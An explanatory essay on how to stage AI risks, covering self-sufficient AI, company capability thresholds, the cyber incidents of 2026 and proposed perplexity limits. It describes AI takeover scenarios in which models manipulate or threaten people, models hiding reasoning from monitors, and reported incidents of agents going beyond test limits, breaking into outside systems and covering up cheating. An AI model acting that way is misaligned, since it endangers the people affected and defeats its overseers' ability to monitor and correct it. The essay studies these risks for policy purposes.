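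If AI caused all of the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR estimated, removing the AI would cut Anthropic's pace by 47 percent. Removing the staff would probably cut it by much more, which would mean that Anthropic has not reached research parity. The estimate can't be used to judge adequacy, because agents that could manage 1 percent of the present pace without people would already count as adequate.

Cotra gave her dates before this study, and she may now expect the research milestones sooner. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes her as saying that Anthropic seems to have passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

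### Self-sufficient AI

A few months earlier, in *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) had proposed the milestone that matters most for human extinction. It is a population of AI systems, together with their chips, robots and power supply, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every person suddenly died.

This would take a wide range of abilities. As Cotra explains in Planned Obsolescence, the AIs would first have to keep their existing power lines, data centres and repair robots working. For a while, they might make more copies of themselves by improving their software. Eventually they would need new hardware, so they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build somewhere to put them. Over longer periods, they would have to replace materials that ran out and prepare for disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

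Being able to do the work isn't enough to make AI independent of human labour. If AI could run a power station but people still did the work, there might be too few robots in place to keep the electricity on after the people died. Cotra considers it an advantage that the definition requires more than ability, because she expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

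Self-sufficiency is close to production adequacy, but slightly harder to reach. If a tenth of the world's AI chips failed each year and the AIs, working without people, could replace only half of those, they would have reached production adequacy but not self-sufficiency, because the number of working chips would keep falling. Cotra also expects a period when nobody can tell whether AI is self-sufficient, because robots do most of the work and it isn't clear how much the AIs need the few people still working.

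### Takeover before extinction

A misaligned AI that killed everyone before AI was self-sufficient would also stop running, since nobody would be left to maintain its power supply. So an AI that has to keep running to achieve its goals has a reason to keep people alive until AI is self-sufficient. In Turchin and Denkenberger's table, an AI that can't yet take over the world already uses human bodies as raw material. If Cotra's argument is right, the table places this risk too early, unless robots can already do the work.

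The argument applies only to an AI that needs to survive and understands what it depends on. An AI might misjudge how long its robots could last, or have a goal it could achieve before the power failed. Terrorists who used AI to make a pathogen might not care what happened to the AI. Extinction could therefore come before AI is self-sufficient, but a competent AI with long-term goals would probably not deliberately cause it that early.

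Takeover without extinction could come much sooner, because hacking and persuasion don't require a robot workforce. Cotra thinks AI systems might control the world while people still did essential physical work, and that they might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or threatening people, perhaps in secret. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes a risk that out-of-control AI agents could try to overthrow a government in 2027, and might succeed. That would be about five years before Cotra's spring date for production parity.

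People would have some leverage during those years because the AIs would need them. Engineers could refuse to repair a power station, for example. But they would have to know whom they were working for and be able to act together, and a persuasive AI could make both difficult.

thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, accordingly separates the time until the point of no return from the time until a visible takeover and the time until everyone is dead. A government that put "AI takeover" and "extinction from AI" in the same stage would miss years in which people were alive but had lost control. Cotra warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before putting safety measures in place. She does think the milestone can help people spot trouble earlier, since a model attempting a takeover would be trying to depend less on people, and developers could watch for that.

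### How soon could robots do the work?

Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a writer who covers robots and self-driving cars, debated this question in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*. Cotra thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Her mid-2032 median for production parity implies an earlier date, because AI that had reached parity would presumably already be self-sufficient. Lee gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 percent.

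Lee's main reason was that physical technology always takes longer than people expect. Six years earlier, he had written about Starship, whose small wheeled robots delivered lunches around a university campus. They worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, probably because maintenance takes labour and the profits are small. Humanoid robots are much more complicated, and Lee thought it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with human abilities to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable machines.

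Cotra asked whether today's humanoid robots are of so little use because they have bad bodies or bad brains. She suspected the brains, which AI progress could fix quickly. Lee thought the bodies were also far behind. The human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. A person can also work for decades, whereas a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for two hours on a battery and need repairs after a few days.

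The two also disagreed about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that workers never write down. Lee imagined everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing and leaving behind their machines and textbooks. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan each know how to deal with the faults of particular machines. Cotra replied that companies would train AI on those tasks because automating them is profitable. She also said AI might become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

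Lee wasn't sure that replacing the workers in a chip factory would be profitable, because it would save their wages but might not make the factory run any faster. Cotra and the interviewer, Clara Collier, answered that the profit would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, and America struggles to find trained staff for new plants. Lee accepted that more factories would be profitable. But if the shortage is of expertise rather than manual workers, robots won't fix it until AI has the expertise too.

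Further up the supply chain, thousands of minor parts and materials come from firms with much less to gain from automation. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to become able to do these jobs at around the same time, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together. Lee expects companies to keep buying specialised machines that do 95 to 99 percent of a job and paying someone to do the rest. If he is right, machines could do nearly all the work of AI production and still fall short of adequacy, because output would stop without the people who do the rest.

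Cotra also thinks AI might avoid the problem by inventing something better than robots, such as tiny self-replicating machines based on biology. Lee agrees that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way, but thinks it might take decades. Because AI might find an alternative to robots, it is hard to rule out an early date using evidence about robots.

### Evidence from 2026

The best evidence on robot numbers comes from Epoch AI. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They don't trust the trend because it starts from a small base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

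They then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. In past emergencies, demand multiplied the yearly growth factor of production by roughly 1.4 to 2.2. American fighter plane production, for example, went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold a year in the Second World War. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere.

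The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs about six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 robots if nobody else buys any. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

If the surge in demand came at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They find 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things went unusually well. They assume people run the factories, and they leave out the effect of robots building robots. Cotra's sequence, in which superhuman AI researchers come first, could therefore be faster.

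The number of robots working at once also depends on how long they last. If factories made 10 million a year and each lasted five years, there would eventually be 50 million at work. If each lasted a week, there would be fewer than 200,000. This supports Lee's emphasis on durability, because Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies.

There is less evidence about whether the brains are ready. Denain and Rivière note that better software has often made up for limited hardware in robotics. The company Physical Intelligence, for example, has done high-precision work with simple grippers. This gives some support to Cotra's view that the brains matter more, but it doesn't show how long the machines would last.

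In the debate with Lee, Cotra also pointed to Google DeepMind's videos of general-purpose robots coping with slight changes in their surroundings. Self-sufficiency would take much more, because robots would have to deal with their own failures, including in mines and power stations that nobody has arranged for them.

### How would anyone know?

Nobody can observe adequacy directly, because a company that handed its research to AI that could only just manage it would lose nearly all its progress, and no company would do that. A company could instead run a small test by giving a group of agents a fixed budget and no human help. The test would have to last for months, since agents might work for weeks before getting stuck.

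Production is even harder to test. An automated factory might run unattended for a weekend but still need people when a part wore out. A full test would include every supplier and run long enough that the machines had to replace one another.

Cotra and Lee would both watch some of the same indirect signs, such as how many humanoids companies make and how good they are. Lee would pay particular attention to cost and repairs. Cheap, reliable robots in large numbers would change his mind even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign equipment to have bigger knobs. If robotics advanced quickly but companies built few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people were still essential. Cotra would also look for automation of any kind spreading through the supply chain, and would move her dates later if she didn't see it.

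She most wants to know how many people the AI population needs to keep it going, and guesses that today it needs tens of millions. Researchers could map the supply chain, estimate the number and update it each year, without removing anyone from their job. A fall in the number would also be a sign that takeover was becoming easier. An AI that needed ten million workers would have to control something like a country, but one that needed a thousand could rely on people it had threatened or won over. They might not need special skills if it could direct them through cameras and earpieces. Lee thought AI might be able to run a whole society that way a decade or more before robots could replace people. It would still take tens of millions of workers, Lee thought, because people have to be on site, for example when a machine breaks down at a mine in Chile.

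## What if each risk has its own capability threshold?

Cotra's milestones put every danger on one sequence, as do the levels of AGI and the steps in automating AI research. The safety policies of the companies that build the most advanced AI instead set a separate threshold for each of a few dangers. Each policy describes what an AI would have to be able to do before a danger becomes serious, and which safeguards the company would then need. A model can be past the threshold for one danger and far short of the threshold for another, so AI as a whole isn't at any particular stage.

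METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with policies of this kind, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The best known are those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

### Three company frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each category has two thresholds. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a model with Critical capability could open new ones. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical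 model needs them during development. A Critical model might do damage from inside the company before its release.

OpenAI's scheme has no separate category for misalignment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from outside the company, points out that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment. This link makes some sense, because a misaligned AI that can't break into computers would find it hard to escape its developer's control.

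Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, with a more tentative set for misalignment. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added Tracked Capability Levels to the framework. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these come earlier, when a risk is significant but not yet critical, and trigger an assessment and some precautions. For misuse risks, the update also requires stronger protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups.

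Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to pair each threshold with a required set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Under the 2025 version, the company could release a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds, or if it had passed one and Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and checked that the model needed nothing stronger. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The latest version (2026) relies more on Risk Reports, in which the company estimates how dangerous its models are and argues for the estimate. Thresholds still appear in these reports, but crossing one has less automatic effect.

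All three companies have set a threshold for AI that helps non-experts make a biological weapon. The table gives Anthropic's threshold from its 2025 policy.

| Company | Who receives the help | How much help counts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help to make or obtain a weapon and use it | ASL-3 safeguards on use and against theft of the model |
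| OpenAI (High) | Novices with a basic relevant background | Meaningful help to make a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Safeguards before release |
| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | Enough to raise the expected harm on a severe scale | A review of whether safeguards are adequate before release |

A model could cross one of these thresholds and not another, even though they sound alike. OpenAI compares each model with the tools available in 2021, so a new model can count as High even if it adds nothing to what last year's models could do. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, which also depends on how many people want to make a weapon and how well others can stop them. If governments began screening every order of synthetic DNA, an unchanged model might drop back below Google DeepMind's threshold but stay above OpenAI's.

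### The record of crossings

Companies usually announce that a model has reached a threshold in its system card, the safety report they publish with it. The main announcements of 2025 and 2026 include these:

| Date | Model | Danger | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyberattack | Passed an early-warning mark below the critical level |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Biological and other weapons of mass destruction | Anthropic could not rule out the threshold and applied ASL-3 |
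| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | Biological and chemical weapons | OpenAI treated it as High |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyberattack | OpenAI treated it as High |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's Astra | Cyberattack | OpenAI could not rule out Critical |

Automated AI research seems to be next. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. Six months later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

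Biological weapons came first, then cyberattack, then perhaps AI research. That order partly reflects where the companies set their thresholds. OpenAI's High threshold for biology requires a model to help a novice, which it might do by explaining things well. The High threshold for cyberattack requires it to remove a bottleneck, for example by carrying out whole attacks alone on reasonably well-defended targets. If OpenAI had set the cyberattack threshold at helping a novice to hack, cyberattack might have come first.

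### Precautionary declarations

In most of these announcements, the company says that it could not rule out that its model had crossed a threshold, which is a weaker claim than saying that it had. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company reached this conclusion about Astra from a few days of internal tests and expert opinions.

Companies make such declarations because nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle the question. For biology, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a substitute in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with an AI and some without. If the two groups do equally well, the AI probably isn't much help. If the group with the AI does somewhat better, evaluators still have to guess whether the difference would hold in a real laboratory. A company that waited for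 certainty might release a dangerous model in the meantime, so companies apply the safeguards as soon as their test results are no longer reassuring.

This is a sensible safety rule, but it has drawbacks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a reply to critics in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admits that the company's biology filters block a good deal of legitimate research and that competitors advertise their more permissive models.

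For staging, though, it means each date in the table records a company's decision. The model may have lacked the ability on that date, or an earlier model may have had it without anyone noticing. Two companies with equally capable models could also declare a threshold months apart because one had better tests or was more cautious. The dates are good evidence of when the companies began to treat a danger as current, but weaker evidence of when it became current.

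### Which dangers are present?

The companies themselves say two dangers are already present: AI that helps people with modest training make known biological or chemical weapons, and AI that carries out large-scale cyberattacks. On the first, Amodei writes that Anthropic has seen worrying results in trials with volunteers and has blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons.

Worse versions of both may come later. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology if it can help an expert develop a dangerous new pathogen, or can carry out the whole process without people. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also treats new kinds of weapon as a separate threshold. "AI-assisted bioterrorism" therefore belongs in two stages, depending on whether the terrorists copy a known weapon or invent one.

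Misalignment is harder to place because it depends on what an AI tends to do as well as what it can do. In a 2025 practice report on misalignment, Anthropic explained that its policy had so far come into force mainly because of human misuse, and that commitments on misalignment would follow for later models. Misalignment had become a current obligation by the August 2026 Risk Report, which covers it first and in more than 60 pages.

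Many other risks have no threshold. None of the three frameworks has one for mass unemployment or permanent dictatorship, perhaps because no test of a single model could show when they would happen. Companies also disagree about which risks to include. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in April 2025. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules instead. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later. Someone using the frameworks to decide which risks are near would place manipulation differently depending on the company, and couldn't place unemployment at all.

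### Did harm follow the cyber thresholds?

If the thresholds are in the right place, harm should be rare before a model reaches one and more likely afterwards. The cyber incidents of 2026 allow a rough check.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a set-up mistake had left them online. One case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

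The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar experience when it tested another model, Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access. The rate of nine in 43 is more relevant to what a capable model does when it has the opportunity than the four cases in 481 million transcripts, because in most of those transcripts the model probably had no chance to reach an outside system. However, the higher rate comes from one model doing one kind of task.

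OpenAI's agents broke into outside databases in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* reports that the agents also violated instructions and covered up cheating. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) suggests that this happened before the company concluded on August 7 that Astra might be Critical.

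The first of these incidents happened a month before OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyberattack. Anthropic had no comparable threshold for its model to cross, because its policy at the time listed cyber operations as something to investigate. The other incidents came to light in the months after February. This timing fits the idea that the danger became real at around the High level, although a few incidents at different companies can't establish it. The incidents also did far less damage than the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars that OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires, so the thresholds haven't yet had their most important test, which is against harm on that scale.

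The route to harm is more informative. Safeguards that a threshold triggers before release protect against criminals who use the finished product. In these cases the developer or a tester was running the model, often with its usual safeguards switched off to measure its capabilities. Some of the danger that the safeguards were supposed to prevent therefore arose before release.

People disagree about whether these incidents count as misalignment. Breakthrough Journal sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, though it accepts that software can do terrible damage without volition. Anthropic first told Congress that its incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, but later withdrew the statement. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and pursued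 their tasks recklessly. Both explanations can be right, since the misconfiguration gave the models an opportunity and a better-behaved model would have stopped when it noticed those signs.

If so, the incidents don't fit neatly into one category, because the ability came from the cyber category and the decision to use it came from the model's training. Separate thresholds can hide a danger that arises when two things are each present at a moderate level.

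### Thresholds without a prepared response

When OpenAI defined its Critical level in April 2025, it had not worked out what it would do if a model reached that level. Sixteen months later it had to decide quickly. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold and required its strictest security for any work involving Astra. Automated monitors now watch the model whenever it uses tools. If they flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, staff are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers.

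These are substantial precautions, and the threshold seems to have prompted many of them. But OpenAI devised them after the warning and plans to add them to the framework. It released the model in September. The threshold served as a warning here, but it didn't show beforehand what the next stage would look like.

### Thresholds that move

Five versions of Anthropic's policy took effect in four and a half months, from version 3.0 on February 24, 2026, to version 3.4 on July 8. Between February and August, Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. It had also relaxed the part of its ASL-3 security standard that concerns theft by insiders in May 2025, about a week before it first applied that standard.

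Some revision of thresholds is inevitable. Nobody knew in 2023 what a dangerous model would look like, and a company that kept a bad threshold to avoid criticism would be less safe. However, a company has the strongest commercial reason to move a threshold just as its models approach it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the change corrects a mistake or just serves the company's interests.

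The largest change came with version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) presented as a way to keep what had worked and improve the rest. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the new version abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a Russian summary of the announcement, gives some of Anthropic's reasons: the thresholds were blurrier than the company had expected, governments were slow to regulate, and a single company could hardly meet the strictest requirements on its own. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

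Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. He also argues more generally that a company has far more influence over its rivals when it is at the frontier, which is a serious argument against pausing alone. If one careful developer pauses for a year while three careless ones continue, the danger arrives at almost the same time and the careful developer has less say in what happens. But the threshold marked a boundary between stages because the company had committed to behaving differently after crossing it. Without that commitment, crossing the threshold may lead only to another report.

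Anthropic has since slowed down voluntarily. Amodei points out that it had Mythos-class models in February 2026 and waited until June to release them widely, giving companies time to improve their defences. In November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* replies that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training starts. Outsiders also can't check Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones, because Anthropic decides which work counts.

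### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviewers could make thresholds harder to relax. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" in February.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of safeguards and alignment training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought its monitoring was weaker than it appeared, because of examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version.

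If the models are safe because they are weak, that conclusion no longer holds once they get stronger. The report covered models up to July 15, and METR published its review 14 weeks later, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5. For misalignment, the threshold may be the point at which a model could do harm if it tried. No company can announce that date in advance, and a review that takes three months could miss it.

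The review was also fairly light. It was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for the November review of automated research, but Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence about how much AI was speeding up its work. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement that the threshold was close.

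Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing. An auditor needs a precise claim to check, and companies don't yet make precise claims about the risk of losing control of AI. They report good scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on the tests. This is less of a problem for biology and cyberattacks, where an evaluator can at least watch a model succeed or fail at a task. The case for separate thresholds is therefore strongest for dangers that involve human misuse and weakest for loss of control, which many researchers consider the worst danger.

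Honest reporting also depends on the people who do it. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, discusses an essay in which Robinson argues that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough and that the remedy has to go deeper than specific rules.

### Thresholds in law

European and Californian rules both name particular dangers, but neither sets a capability threshold for them. Each begins with a general threshold based on computing power. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶.

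The rules address separate risks afterwards. The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, lists four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. Signatories must define levels of risk for each. SB 53 covers AI that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. It requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use. Both specify which risks a company has to consider, but the company sets the thresholds.

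The general threshold may already be out of date. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. If California counts operations the same way, most of these models would fall outside its definition of a frontier model, even though Anthropic's models are among the most capable. They would probably still exceed the European figure, which is ten times lower.

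Calvin also complains that Anthropic's separate framework for legal compliance has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. That is an important gap after the incidents of 2026.

### A series of limits on one scale

OpenAI has since proposed something closer to a shared measure of AI progress. On November 22, 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* set out the underlying policy, which would limit how far AI exceeds people and require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each successive threshold.

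Perplexity comes from the probability that a model gives to each word or fragment of text before seeing it. If the probabilities for N fragments are p₁ to p_N, then:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice between two equally likely options. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, before they train the model to follow instructions or to solve problems through reinforcement learning.

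*OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on text from its own codebase. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right answer rose from 37 to 40 percent. Pachocki says that "transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared once the loss fell below 0.8, and that a model at 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. He expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, where the typical probability would be about 50 percent.

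A single scale has advantages. Developers can measure loss before they know what a model can do, whereas most danger thresholds require tests of a finished or nearly finished system. A limit on that scale could also restrain abilities that nobody has thought to test.

But the scale doesn't show which danger is coming. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on it. thezvi also notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, then started to fall again with GPT-5.3. OpenAI made its High declaration for biology in July 2025, during the flat period, and the one for cyberattack with GPT-5.3-Codex. Loss might have given some warning of the cyberattack crossing, but not of the biology one.

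### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026) responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main one is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. IT之家 reports that he used Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index for a comparison with OpenAI's models.

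| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable.

His other objections are about how companies would react. They could manipulate the measure, or put more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to seek high scores instead of doing what people want. Kaplan also warns that they could use the delay to find better training methods (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). A limit on loss might therefore delay some dangers but make misalignment happen sooner. Kaplan has weak evidence for this worry. Among recent Claude models, those with more pretraining did better on automated tests for misalignment, though larger models may also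 be better at recognising when they are being tested.

OpenAI had anticipated part of this. Pachocki admits in his post that loss misses gains from reasoning, that developers' figures are hard to compare, and that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. The company wants to use loss alongside other tests. Still, the proposal is far from complete. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that he didn't say who would verify it.

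Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that models anyone can download improved 52 percent as fast at a fixed perplexity as the best such models did, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It might achieve less, since companies would work harder on everything the limit left out. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) concludes that a temporary limit would be good but worse than other ways of slowing down. It also gives an example of how easy the measure is to cheat. A developer could presumably build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and it would do badly at predicting ordinary text.

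Kaplan would use several measures together, including capability tests after all training is finished, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, and auditors inside the companies. He would also have developers wait before using a new model to build its successor. Using several measures is closer to having separate thresholds, though the capability index is a general scale.

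Although the two companies argue about perplexity, both want to know whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI wants the decision to pass the first limit to depend on this, and Kaplan wants to test it directly. Monitoring currently relies heavily on reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Kaplan accepts that larger models can do more of that reasoning without writing it down, and says Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote when asked to. A company could therefore lose the ability to monitor a model before the model crossed any threshold for weapons or hacking, which would make every later measurement less reliable.

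## Does it matter which transformation comes first?

Separate thresholds account for dangers arriving at different times, but not for the way an early change can make a later one easier or harder to handle. A country where AI had put a tenth of workers out of a job would have different politics, and perhaps a different kind of government, by the time superintelligence arrived. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that people should therefore try to work out which transformation will come first.

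The essay lists 18 candidate transformations in five groups. AI might speed up economic growth, accelerate science, change how people find information and make decisions, shift power between groups, or raise existential problems such as a takeover. The group about power includes mass unemployment, centralised armies and easy access to knowledge of bioweapons. The newsletter version, Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, adds that most of these changes will be gradual and will overlap. Forethought treats them as thresholds only to make their order easier to discuss.

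### Three paths

In a silent intelligence explosion, AI changes little in the wider world until a breakthrough lets it improve itself rapidly. People then suddenly face superintelligent agents, which may be misaligned. Takeover is the early risk, and mass unemployment comes later, if at all. Governments and companies would still be much like today's, so planners know roughly what setting to prepare for. Forethought suggests preparing to automate safety research, and perhaps preparing a coordinated slowdown to lengthen the critical period. Most other problems could wait until superintelligence can help with them.

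In a turbocharged economy, AI takes on longer and longer tasks and growth rises in many industries. The early risks are unemployment, extreme concentration of wealth, and wars over technologies that faster research has produced. The intelligence explosion comes later, after people have learned by trial and error to handle AI agents of roughly human ability. Useful preparation includes legal and technical rules for those agents, and plans in case private groups outgrow the governments that regulate them. AI would be a major political issue by then, which makes plans that require strong political will more realistic. Forethought cites an Epoch AI article that argues for roughly this order.

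In Forethought's other path, "epistemics first", better collective knowledge comes before the other transformations. AI becomes a background part of how people search, decide and coordinate. The early risk is that it misleads or manipulates the people who rely on it. If this path goes well, leaders will understand their situation better than anyone can today, and large groups may be able to reach agreements that are now impractical. To prepare, Forethought would find ways to measure which tools are trustworthy and lay the groundwork for ambitious agreements. It would put less effort into plans that depend on today's ways of making collective decisions.

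The same risk can arise at very different stages on different paths. Mass unemployment comes before superintelligence in a turbocharged economy and after it in a silent intelligence explosion. A retraining programme that takes ten years to set up could be valuable in the first case but pointless in the second.

### Why work on the early changes?

Forethought thinks people today may have more influence over early transformations than over late ones. Only people living before the first transformation can prepare for it, but those who live through it can still prepare for the next. By then, more people will probably be paying attention to AI.

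AI may also do much of the later work. Ten people working for five years do 50 person-years of research. A million AI researchers of the same quality could do as much in about 26 minutes, if they could divide the work that finely. Human effort on a late problem might therefore add almost nothing to what AI does once the problem is close.

This argument has an important exception, because people can't safely hand research to an AI they don't trust. Someone has to make the first automated researchers trustworthy before handing work over to them, and doing so bears directly on the risk of AI takeover. The argument is therefore a good reason to postpone questions such as how to treat emulations of human brains, but it gives little reason to postpone work on misalignment. Leaving later problems to later people also fails if the first transformation is a point of no return. Forethought accepts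 that some late transitions need early work, and that the earliest changes may be too small to deserve the most attention.

Its remaining reason is that early transformations are easier to predict than later ones. That is probably true, but people predict even the near future badly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the consulting firm McKinsey's latest survey of organisations that use AI. In 2025, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their own organisation's workforce over the next year, but in 2026 only 14 percent said it had done so. Forethought gives a similar warning, citing an optimistic 1991 essay on hypertext, the linked pages that make up the web, which doubted that hypertext could easily reach as many readers as serious books.

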